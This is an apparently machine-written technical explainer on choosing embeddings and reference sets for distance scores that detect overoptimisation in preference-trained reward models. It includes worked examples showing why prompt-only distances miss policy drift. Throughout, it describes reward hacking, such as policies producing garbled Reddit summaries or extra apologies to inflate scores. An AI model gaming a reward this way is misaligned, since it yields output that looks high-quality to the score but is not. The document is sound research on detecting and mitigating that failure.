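# Choosing the reference set and embedding for distances in preference-trained reward models

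## Reward models, preference pairs and distance scores

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers of language models train one because nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but most people can compare two answers and pick the better one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an approach in which the reward model learns the goal from human feedback and a second model learns by trial and error how to achieve it. However, a reward model also returns a number for text quite unlike anything a person judged, and that number looks the same as any other. A large distance between a new response and the training data is one warning sign that takes little compute to check.

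### Training on pairs

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that most later work copies. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 language model on answers written by contractors, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Such a preference dataset is a list of triples (x, chosen, rejected), where x is the prompt, "chosen" is the response the contractor preferred, and "rejected" is the other response in the pair.

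To turn comparisons into scores, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It gives each response a score r(x, y) and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

Training then minimises the average over all triples of

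−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the two responses have equal scores, the loss on that pair is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the model assigns the observed label a probability of 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to the same prompt doesn't change it. The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

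The network inside is a language model with its last part replaced. A transformer, the standard architecture, computes one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers, and a language model's final step converts the last of these vectors into predictions of the next token. The reward model drops that step. In its place Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put a linear head, which is just a list of weights w, random at the start of training. Write e(x, y) for the last-layer vector of prompt and response together, its embedding. The score is then

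r(x, y) = w · e(x, y).

Training adjusts both w and the network beneath it. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that the two generalise differently. The network is pretrained on a very large amount of text before it is trained on preference labels, so its vectors should stay informative on new material. The weights w are learned from the preference data alone. On that view, a bad score for an unfamiliar response is mostly due to errors in w, and it is sensible to use e(x, y) to detect unfamiliar responses.

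### Optimising against the score

The policy is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. Optimisation starts from a reference policy, usually the SFT model, and takes one of two common forms.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that its responses score higher. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to response y. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the second term is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. They gave two reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs from straying too far from what was in the reward model's training data.

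Best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Its KL divergence from the reference policy has a closed form, log N − (N−1)/N, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used to compare it with reinforcement learning. The divergence is about 6 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000.

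Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling both push responses away from the region where people gave labels. Most of the comparisons used to train Ouyang and colleagues' reward model came from supervised policies, and only some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning proceeds, the policy's responses to the same prompts change, which is called policy drift. Best-of-N does not change the policy, but it selects responses that the reference policy would rarely give and that may be just as rare in the labelled data. Suppose the reward model overrates some unusual responses and underrates others by the same amount. Both methods favour the overrated responses, so the errors accumulate in the optimised output instead of cancelling out, even if the reward model has good average accuracy on ordinary responses.

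The result is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in a model that summarises Reddit posts. They optimised a series of policies against an early reward model to different degrees, then asked labellers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. The most heavily optimised summaries repeatedly describe somebody who "stubbornly" does something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and close with "pls halp", though they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

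Measuring this with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose output they treated as the truth. Such a stand-in for true quality is a gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised against those. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward (counted from zero at the start) followed

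- d(α − βd) for best-of-N,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted constants that depend on, among other things, the size of the reward model (this β is not the penalty weight above). The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning the peak comes at log d = α/β − 1.

A developer can't rely on KL divergence alone to decide when to stop trusting the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues warn against using it this way across methods, since reinforcement learning requires far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain. A policy change unrelated to reward can add KL, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little. KL also compares only two policies, so it contains no information about which responses people labelled.

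### Three distance scores

A distance score can use that information. An encoder turns each example in a collection, called the reference set, into a vector, giving e₁, …, eₙ. A distance score is any function of a new vector e that grows as e becomes less like those n vectors. Three kinds matter here.

The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding e from the reference set is √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)), where μ is the mean of the reference vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. It measures how far e is from the mean, giving less weight to differences in directions where the reference set varies more.

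The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour is ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = e/‖e‖ is the embedding e rescaled to length one and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference vector after the same rescaling. It is large when fewer than k reference examples lie close by.

Predictor error is ‖g(e) − f(e)‖², where f is a fixed function, such as a network with random weights, and g is a second network trained to match f on the reference set only. Because g tends to match f well near the reference examples and poorly elsewhere, the error serves as the distance.

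The scaling in the Mahalanobis formula can greatly change distances. Suppose the reference vectors have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 along two uncorrelated axes. A step of length 1 has a distance of 0.1 along the wide axis and 10 along the narrow one. The method entered this field through image classifiers. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fitted one mean per image class, with a covariance shared by all classes, and took the distance to the nearest mean. Preference data have no such classes, so the usual adaptation uses a single mean.

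Whether a mean and a covariance describe the reference set adequately is open to dispute. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that classifying images by Mahalanobis distance worked about as well as using the network's own output, or better, which suggests that assuming a bell-shaped distribution is not far off for those networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) argues that this assumption is strong and may not hold, so it uses nearest neighbours instead. The assumption fails, for example, when the reference set consists of two tight clusters of equal size, say code answers and cooking answers. The mean is then halfway between the clusters, and a point there has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no reference example is near it.

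Rescaling a reward model's embedding e to length one discards information that affects the reward. Since r = w · e, doubling the length of e doubles the score, but a neighbour distance computed on rescaled vectors stays the same. The Mahalanobis variant in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) has the same limitation because it rescales vectors before fitting the mean and covariance. How much this matters depends on how much the lengths vary in a given network.

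Why should distance have anything to do with error in the score? Zhang and colleagues give the clearest argument. Let w be the learned weights and v the weights that would give the true reward, assuming that some linear head on these embeddings nearly does so. Build a matrix M by adding up e eᵀ over every chosen and rejected response in the preference dataset, plus a small multiple of the identity. Then

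|w · e − v · e| ≤ ‖w − v‖_M × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where ‖u‖_M means √(uᵀ M u). The first factor is a property of the training run and is the same for every response. The second is a distance score, a close relative of Mahalanobis distance that measures from the origin instead of the mean. It is small along directions in which the training embeddings vary a lot, because there the data pin w down, and large along directions the data barely touch.

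The full theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves a constant on the right-hand side. It also gives only an upper bound on the error, so a distant response may still have an accurate score. However, in a gold-reward experiment with a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that this quantity rose as the gap between the two models' scores widened.

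### Putting a score to use

The most direct use is to subtract the distance s from the reward and optimise what remains:

r(x, y) − λ s(x, y), with λ setting the price of being far away.

Suppose one response has reward 4 and distance 6, and another has reward 3 and distance 1. At λ = 0.5, subtracting λ times the distance gives totals of 1 and 2.5, so the second response now ranks higher. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the same form with a different s, the variance among several reward models trained from different random seeds. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty with their own score. Against plain reinforcement learning, the penalised policy won 50% of comparisons and lost 30% on summaries of Reddit posts, and won 33.5% and lost 27% on a dialogue dataset. They think penalising each response separately is too pessimistic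 and prefer a method that guards against the worst plausible w for the whole batch.

The other use of distances is to flag unfamiliar responses. The threshold can come from the reference set itself. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes each reference example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the set, then sets the cut-off so that only a chosen fraction of these distances exceed it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead derive the threshold from theory in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. If the reference vectors follow a normal distribution in m dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with mean m. A distance of 32, or about 1,000 when squared, is therefore typical in 1,000 dimensions but extremely large in 10. They flag a response when the probability of a distance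 at least as large as its own is below, for example, 1%, and track the flagged share during training as a signal to stop early. Leike and colleagues had earlier suggested handing unfamiliar cases to a human.

A large distance means that an output is unfamiliar, but not necessarily that it is bad. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, the lightly optimised summaries had also moved away from the reference policy, and labellers liked them better.

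### Four choices

None of the formulas above says what e is the embedding of, or where the reference vectors come from. Four choices settle that.

1. The unit is the thing the encoder embeds: the prompt alone, the prompt with its response, or a pair of responses to the same prompt. For a pair, the natural vector is the difference vector, one embedding minus the other.
2. The reference set may be the preference dataset, samples from the reference policy, or some other collection.
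3. The encoder may be the reward model or a separate network.
4. The layer and the pooling fix which of the encoder's internal vectors to take, and how to reduce one vector per token to one per text. Two common pooling rules are to keep the last token's vector and to average over all tokens.

One of the overoptimised Reddit summaries shows how much a distance score depends on the reference set and embedding. The post is from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics, and the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The analysis that follows is reasoned from the definitions, not measured.

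If only the prompt is embedded, this summary is near the reference set, because the post is ordinary and the distance doesn't depend on whether the summary is fluent or garbled. If the response is embedded too, and the reference set consists of fluent summaries, this summary should be far from it, because hardly any of them read like this one. The difference vector between this summary and a human-written one of the same post is probably also unusual, since two fluent summaries seldom differ in this way.

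With the response still as the unit, the distance also depends on the reference set. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in rounds, and some of the summaries they sent to labellers came from the current policy. After a round that included garbled summaries like this one, the preference dataset would contain close neighbours, so this summary's distance from that dataset would shrink, but its distance from the original SFT model's samples would not change.

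The choice of encoder can also reverse the result. A network trained to group texts by topic may well place this summary near the human-written one, since both are about a man putting off gymnastics, while a network sensitive to spelling and register would separate them. Pooling can obscure the difference even with the second network. If the post has 300 tokens and the summary has 50, an average over all tokens gives the post six-sevenths of the weight, and in a left-to-right model the post's token vectors are the same whichever summary follows. The last token's vector is computed after the whole summary and isn't averaged with the post's vectors.

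## Prompt distance and why it misses policy drift

Embedding the prompt alone takes the least compute. A prompt-only score s(x) is the distance from a prompt x to the prompts in the preference dataset, by any of the three formulas above. A developer needs to compute it only once per prompt and can do so before the policy generates a response. However, as in the gymnastics example, s(x) is the same for every response to a prompt.

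*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can raise its reward by apologising more. The prompts stay the same, so s(x) doesn't change.

### Optimisation changes the responses, not the prompts

Write the distribution of prompt-response pairs as p(x)π(y|x), where p(x) describes which prompts turn up and π(y|x) which responses the policy gives to them. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts updates π and leaves p(x) alone. Let π₀ be the policy that wrote the labelled responses and π₁ the policy after training. Then

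p(x)π₁(y|x) / p(x)π₀(y|x) = π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x),

and the prompt term is gone. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same cancellation to reweight preference data towards the current policy. Their weight for a labelled triple is

π₁(chosen|x) π₁(rejected|x) / [π₀(chosen|x) π₀(rejected|x)].

The probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other cancels too, since it doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

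The distribution of s(x) over the training prompts is therefore the same at the last step as at the first. If the developer optimises on prompts from a different source than the preference dataset, s(x) will show a gap, but that gap exists before training starts and doesn't grow. This assumes a frozen encoder. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports that a policy's internal vectors for the same prompt and response differ significantly between training steps, so s(x) could change on identical text if the live policy is the encoder. It also assumes that prompts contain none of the policy's own output. In a multi-turn conversation, the second prompt includes the policy's first answer, so that prompt drifts with the policy.

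Meanwhile the reward model's error does change. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the best Bradley-Terry reward model depends on which policy sampled the responses. The same prompts with different responses would have produced a different reward model. Ackermann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a network too limited to represent human preferences exactly. Even when trained on unlimited labels for π₀'s responses, such a network will generally have a higher loss on π₁'s responses than the best network of the same kind.

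The paper illustrates this with a task that has only one prompt, where a "response" is a point in a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface over it. A small reward model accurately ranked pairs of points from the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. With only one prompt, s(x) has the same value throughout training, so it cannot reflect this drop in accuracy.

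*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) measured the effect in language models over three training runs with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It paired the trained policy's responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts and used a gold model to judge which was better. The reward model picked the better response 75.9%, 71.6% and 74.8% of the time when the responses contained only choices that its training data supported, but 58.1%, 62.3% and 59.0% of the time for unsupported responses. Guessing gives 50%, so on average the reward model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

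### Subtracting a prompt score changes nothing

Suppose a developer penalises unfamiliar prompts by optimising r(x, y) − λs(x). However large λ is, the penalty does not change which response best-of-N selects or which policy is optimal for reinforcement learning.

Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the penalty λs(x) lowers all their scores equally. In this invented example with N = 4, the prompt is at distance 6 and λ is 0.5. The last two columns instead base the penalty on each response's own distance.

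| Response | Reward | Reward − 0.5 × prompt distance | Response distance | Reward − 0.5 × response distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −1.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.7 | −0.3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| D | 4.1 | 1.1 | 6 | 1.1 |

D scores highest by 1.4 points both on the raw reward and after the prompt penalty, and its lead would be the same at λ = 50. With the response penalty, C scores highest.

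For reinforcement learning, the gradient on one prompt is the average, over the policy's own responses, of (r(x, y) − λs(x)) ∇log π(y|x). The part that comes from the penalty is

−λs(x) Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = −λs(x) Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = −λs(x) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one. The penalty can change the noise in the gradient, but not its average. Take a policy with one parameter θ that gives response A with probability σ(θ) and response B otherwise, and start at θ = 0, where both are equally likely. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the rewards are 4 and 2, sampling A gives a gradient estimate of 2 and sampling B gives −1, for an average of 0.5. Subtract 3 from both rewards and each sample gives exactly 0.5. Subtract 10 and the two estimates are −3 and 4, which also average 0.5.

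Common implementations also remove most of the noise. Ackermann and colleagues write the gradient in terms of the advantage, which is the reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. A prompt penalty lowers both by the same amount, leaving the advantage unchanged. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) estimates the average from several responses to the same prompt, so the penalty cancels exactly in every batch. PPO trains a second network to predict the average, so some noise remains until that network learns s(x).

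*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses this freedom to add a prompt-dependent constant to the reward so that rewards average about zero on every prompt, which helps stabilise training.

The penalty also cancels in the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty. On one prompt the objective is the average reward minus β KL(π‖π_ref). Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

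Solving this for r and substituting turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't involve π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. Replacing r with r − λs(x) multiplies both Z(x) and the numerator of π* by exp(−λs(x)/β), so the factor cancels and π* is unchanged. For example, suppose the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 1 and 3, and β = 1. The optimum gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and lowering both rewards by 3 doesn't change these probabilities.

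The penalty doesn't change which policy scores highest, even though a real network can't reach a separate optimum for each prompt. Averaged over prompts, the penalty lowers the objective by λ times the mean of s(x), which is the same for every policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, has the same limitation. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) write the reward implicit in a DPO policy as β log(π/π_ref). By the formula for π*, this equals r(x, y) − β log Z(x). Any prompt-only term in r also appears in β log Z(x), so the two cancel.

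### When a prompt score does affect training

A prompt score has an effect only if the developer does something other than subtract it from the reward. The crudest option is to drop prompts that score above a threshold. The policy then learns nothing directly from those prompts, but its behaviour on them may still change because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

A softer option is to multiply each prompt's gradient by a weight that falls as s(x) rises. In the one-parameter example above, a weight of 0.2 cuts the average gradient from 0.5 to 0.1. Weighting the reward and the KL penalty together keeps each prompt's optimum the same and reduces only the prompt's influence on the shared network. If the weight applies to the reward alone, the optimum moves towards the reference policy. In the two-response example, a weight of 0.2 then lowers the second response's probability from 0.45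 to 0.14. In best-of-N, a developer could get a similar effect by drawing fewer samples on unfamiliar prompts.

The developer can also send unfamiliar prompts to a human or a stronger judge, which replaces the doubtful reward. Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues do this in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, using an out-of-distribution score to select the examples. They collect feedback on those examples from an oracle, a judge whose answers they treat as correct, and use the feedback to update both the policy and the reward model. They report improvements on a benchmark for each.

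All of these make training more cautious on new topics, but none of them responds to drift on familiar ones. With fixed prompts and a frozen encoder, the score would select the same prompts at the end of training as at the start.

### Testing prompt shift and response shift separately

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment that changed prompts and responses independently. They tested an open reward model built on DeBERTa, a language encoder that is small by current standards, on the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. To create a shift, they translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish or German. They tried to detect the shifted examples with a score described below. The last column gives the score's AUROC, the probability that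 a random shifted example scores as more unusual than a random ordinary one (50% is chance).

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points, while translating the responses lowered it by 6.6. Calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose only when the responses changed.

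In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words with increasing probability. Noise in the responses again lowered accuracy more than noise in the prompts, and even completely random prompts lowered it less than they had expected. One likely reason is that both responses in a pair share the prompt, so a strange prompt may shift both rewards in the same direction without changing their order. Summaries may also be an easy case, because a reader can often spot the worse of two summaries without seeing the post, which would be harder with two answers to an unseen maths question.

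The results come from one small model on one dataset, and neither translation nor random words resemble the text that optimisation produces. LeVine and colleagues say that the word noise doesn't represent any real shift and that at high noise levels the original preference labels may no longer be valid.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, ran a more realistic version with newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their training responses came from 17 language models. They tested the reward models on new prompts, answered either by the same 17 models or by four others, and used a gold reward model to supply the true ranking. They measured agreement with that ranking by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. For a standard reward model, τ was 0.705 when only the prompts were new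 and 0.587 when the response models were new as well. Agreement fell by more than 10% for most of the reward models they tested. The prompts were equally new in both tests, so a prompt-only score could not have accounted for the difference.

Lin and colleagues also separated prompt shift from response shift. For prompt shift, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. For response shift, they kept the prompts and had Llama 3 models write new responses. They compared ordinary reward models with DPO's implicit reward, and the ordinary ones did better under both shifts. Their prompt-shift test isolates prompt shift less well than translating only the prompt does, because summaries of news articles also differ from summaries of Reddit posts.

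### The energy score

The detection score in LeVine and colleagues' experiment isn't a distance at all. It is an energy score, which they adapted from image classifiers, and for a prompt x with responses y₀ and y₁ it is

S = −log(exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁)).

A high S marks the example as unfamiliar. The formula uses only the two rewards, so it needs no embedding or reference set. LeVine and colleagues chose it because the developer of a reward model may not release its training data or give access to its internal vectors.

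This makes the score unsuitable for detecting overoptimisation. S is high when both rewards are low, so it detects unfamiliar text only if such text tends to get low rewards, but overoptimised responses are unfamiliar text with high rewards. If two ordinary responses have rewards of 1 and 2, S is −2.3. If a response with an inflated reward of 8 replaces the second, S drops to −8.0 and the pair looks much more familiar. As reinforcement learning pushes rewards up, S falls whether or not quality improves.

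A second problem is that S depends partly on a per-prompt reward level that the Bradley-Terry loss never fixes. Adding a constant c to both rewards lowers S by c but leaves the loss unchanged. The AUROC of 63.1% for translated prompts suggests that this level still carries some information, but nothing in training guarantees it.

### Reward models that adapt to the policy

If the responses drift and the prompts don't, one remedy is to update the reward model as the policy changes. Collecting new labels on the current policy's responses is slow and expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old labels, using the weights given earlier to make pairs the current policy would be likely to write count for more. In a gold-reward experiment on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, three rounds of their method won 73.6% of comparisons against the reference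 summaries, compared with 62.9% for PPO.

The method raises the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from becoming extreme, so even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely gets a weight of only about 1.1. It also measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% for PPO, 67.5% for PPO with only the new KL penalty, and 71.7% for the full method. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without changing the reward model, though tuning the strength of the KL penalty in ordinary PPO didn't match the full method.

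DIAL, from Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, adapts the embedding instead. It trains a reward model on labelled "source" data and unlabelled "target" data at the same time. One part of the loss is the usual preference loss on the source. The other is an estimate of the Wasserstein distance W₁ between source and target embeddings, roughly the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the first set to turn it into the second. A small extra network learns to estimate W₁, while the language model learns to make it small. They justify this with a bound,

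target error ≤ source error + (K/2) W₁,

where K limits how quickly the reward can change with its input and W₁ is taken over prompts and responses together. If the prompts are fixed, W₁ over prompts alone is zero throughout training, while the W₁ in the bound can grow without any limit from the prompts.

Wu and Choudhury update the reward model as the policy changes. After each epoch of PPO, they sample responses from the updated policy and use them as the target data for adapting the reward model. They tested this on prompts that sound potentially harmful, where the correct behaviour is either to comply or to refuse, so the true reward is easy to check. Across three random seeds, the true reward rose faster than with a fixed reward model, and the final policy did better on a separate evaluation set.

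DIAL has no labels for the drifted responses, and Wu and Choudhury warn that the reward model may learn a shortcut that makes source and target embeddings match without transferring the right preferences. DIAL also moves the embeddings of drifted responses towards those of the labelled data, so any distance computed in the adapted network will tend to shrink even if the rewards are still wrong. A developer who wants to use both DIAL and a distance score should compute the distances with a frozen copy of the network from before adaptation.

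### What prompt novelty is good for

Prompt distance is useful when the prompts change, for example when users bring new topics, languages or tasks to a deployed system. The effect of such changes on performance varies a lot. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models on English questions and answers from Reddit and tested them on translations of both. On legal questions in Korean, the English-trained model had an accuracy of 0.60, against 0.69 for one trained on Korean labels. On simple explanations in Chinese, both kinds of model scored 0.68. A change of task lowered performance far more. A model trained on short fragments of student essays and tested on whole essays had a correlation of 0.52 with human scores, while one trained on whole essays reached 0.86.

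For a deployed system, it makes sense to track s(x) alongside a score that includes the response. A joint embedding of prompt and response reacts to changes in either, so it is hard to tell which has changed without s(x). If both scores rise, users are probably asking about new things. If s(x) stays flat while the other score rises, the policy's answers have changed.

The other good use of prompt distance is to decide which prompts to label next, when there may be no responses to embed yet. A developer can pick prompts far from the existing preference dataset, collect comparisons on them and retrain. Hong and colleagues conclude from their drop in τ that preference datasets also need responses from many different models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that optimisation is safer when the comparisons cover the responses a policy is likely to give afterwards, which is a reason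 to include the current policy among those models.

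## Response embeddings and the variation due to the prompt

A distance score can detect policy drift only if it depends on the response. However, "response embedding" can mean three different vectors, and the distance may not change with the response even when the embedded text includes it.

### Three vectors with one name

- The response-only embedding e(y) comes from an encoder that reads only the response.
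- The joint embedding e(x, y) comes from an encoder that reads the prompt and then the response. The last-layer vector of a reward model is a joint embedding.
- The prompt-centred embedding is e(x, y) − c(x), where c(x) is the average joint embedding of ordinary responses to prompt x.

An embedding is joint if it depends on both the prompt and the response, even if the developer averages only the response tokens' vectors. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged only the output tokens' vectors, but the part of their network that generates the output also uses the input, so these are joint embeddings. The same holds for an average over response tokens in a left-to-right model.

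A fluent answer to the wrong question is a good test of the difference. Suppose a policy is asked to summarise a Reddit post about a landlord dispute but returns a well-written summary of the gymnastics post.

A response-only distance cannot detect this mismatch, because the summary's distance would be the same if it were attached to the right post. The reference set may contain good summaries of the gymnastics post, in which case this one has close neighbours. The distance still detects text that is unusual whatever the prompt. For example, Ren and colleagues' model, trained on BBC articles, often produced "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article, and few reference summaries resemble that.

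A joint embedding can reflect a mismatch between a summary and its post if the network represents how the two are related. Centring makes the mismatch easier to see. For example, ordinary summaries of a post about a landlord all mention a landlord, so c(x) reflects that topic, and a summary about gymnastics should be far from c(x).

Another option is to compare the response with its own prompt. *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) computes a distance between the distributions of the internal vectors for the prompt's tokens and the response's tokens. A larger distance indicates a higher probability of hallucination. The gymnastics summary should score high on this measure, but some correct answers might too, such as code written in reply to an English request.

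### Between-prompt and within-prompt variation

Whether a joint distance reacts to drift depends on the covariance that scales it. Take a reference set with n prompts and k responses to each. Let eᵢⱼ be the embedding of response j to prompt i, cᵢ the mean for prompt i, and μ the overall mean. Each deviation from the overall mean has two parts:

eᵢⱼ − μ = (cᵢ − μ) + (eᵢⱼ − cᵢ).

Multiplying each side by its own transpose and averaging over the reference set gives

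Σ_pooled = Σ_between + Σ_within,

where Σ_between is the average of (cᵢ − μ)(cᵢ − μ)ᵀ and Σ_within is the average of (eᵢⱼ − cᵢ)(eᵢⱼ − cᵢ)ᵀ. The cross terms vanish because the deviations eᵢⱼ − cᵢ add up to zero for each prompt. Σ_between describes how much typical responses differ from one prompt to another, and Σ_within describes how much responses to the same prompt differ.

Suppose the embeddings have a single axis with an overall mean of 0, a between-prompt standard deviation of 10 and a within-prompt standard deviation of 1. The pooled variance is then 100 + 1 = 101, so the pooled standard deviation is about 10.05.

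| Prompt's mean | Response | Drift | Pooled distance from overall mean | Within-prompt distance from prompt's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 10 | 14 | 4 | 1.39 | 4 |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −10 | −6 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 |

A response that has drifted by four within-prompt standard deviations has a distance of only 0.4 under the pooled covariance if its prompt is at the overall mean. If the embeddings are normally distributed, 69% of the reference responses have a larger distance. This response would have to drift by about 26 within-prompt standard deviations to cross a 1% threshold under the pooled covariance, but only 2.6 under the within-prompt covariance. The last two rows are worse because the drift lowers the pooled distance, so a penalty on that distance would favour the drifted response.

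For a prompt at the overall mean, pooling the covariance across prompts divides the within-prompt score by √(1 + R), where R is the ratio of between-prompt to within-prompt variance. This lowers the score by about 30% at R = 1 and by 90% at R = 100. Averaging over many responses helps only a little. At R = 100, if responses to every prompt drift by 4 within-prompt standard deviations, the mean squared distance rises from 1 to 17 under the within-prompt covariance but only from 1 to 1.16 under the pooled one.

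Scores computed from the prompt alone can't detect an unusual response, and embedding the response doesn't by itself fix this. When the prompt accounts for most of the variation in the embeddings, a joint prompt-response distance pooled across prompts mostly measures how unusual the prompt is. Nearest-neighbour distances have a similar weakness, because a response that is atypical for its own prompt may be close to responses to another prompt.

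A developer can measure R directly, since a preference dataset has at least two responses per prompt. The preference loss gives no reason to expect R to be small, because it doesn't push the network to discard what responses to the same prompt share.

Miao and colleagues report a case where pooling worked. They fitted one mean and one covariance to SFT responses across all prompts, and for four different language models, the responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were much further from this distribution than normal ones. However, their reward model has a compressed internal layer, and training penalises it for keeping information about the text that doesn't help predict the preference label. Much of the information about the topic probably doesn't help, so the compression may have reduced the variation between prompts. They did not see the same outliers in a standard reward model,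 which fits this explanation, but the compression also removes other irrelevant features, which could also explain the difference.

### Centring on responses to the same prompt

The idea of giving each group its own mean goes back to the image classes in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. If each prompt counts as a class, the covariance that the classes share is Σ_within. The paper also gives a recipe for adding a new class without retraining, which is to average the embeddings of a few samples from it and update the shared covariance. For a new prompt, a developer can do the same with k reference responses, then compute

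√((e − c(x))ᵀ Σ_within⁻¹ (e − c(x))).

The image method uses the nearest class mean because the class of a new image is unknown. Here the prompt is known, so the distance should be to that prompt's own mean. Otherwise the misplaced gymnastics summary might get a low score because it is close to the mean of the gymnastics post.

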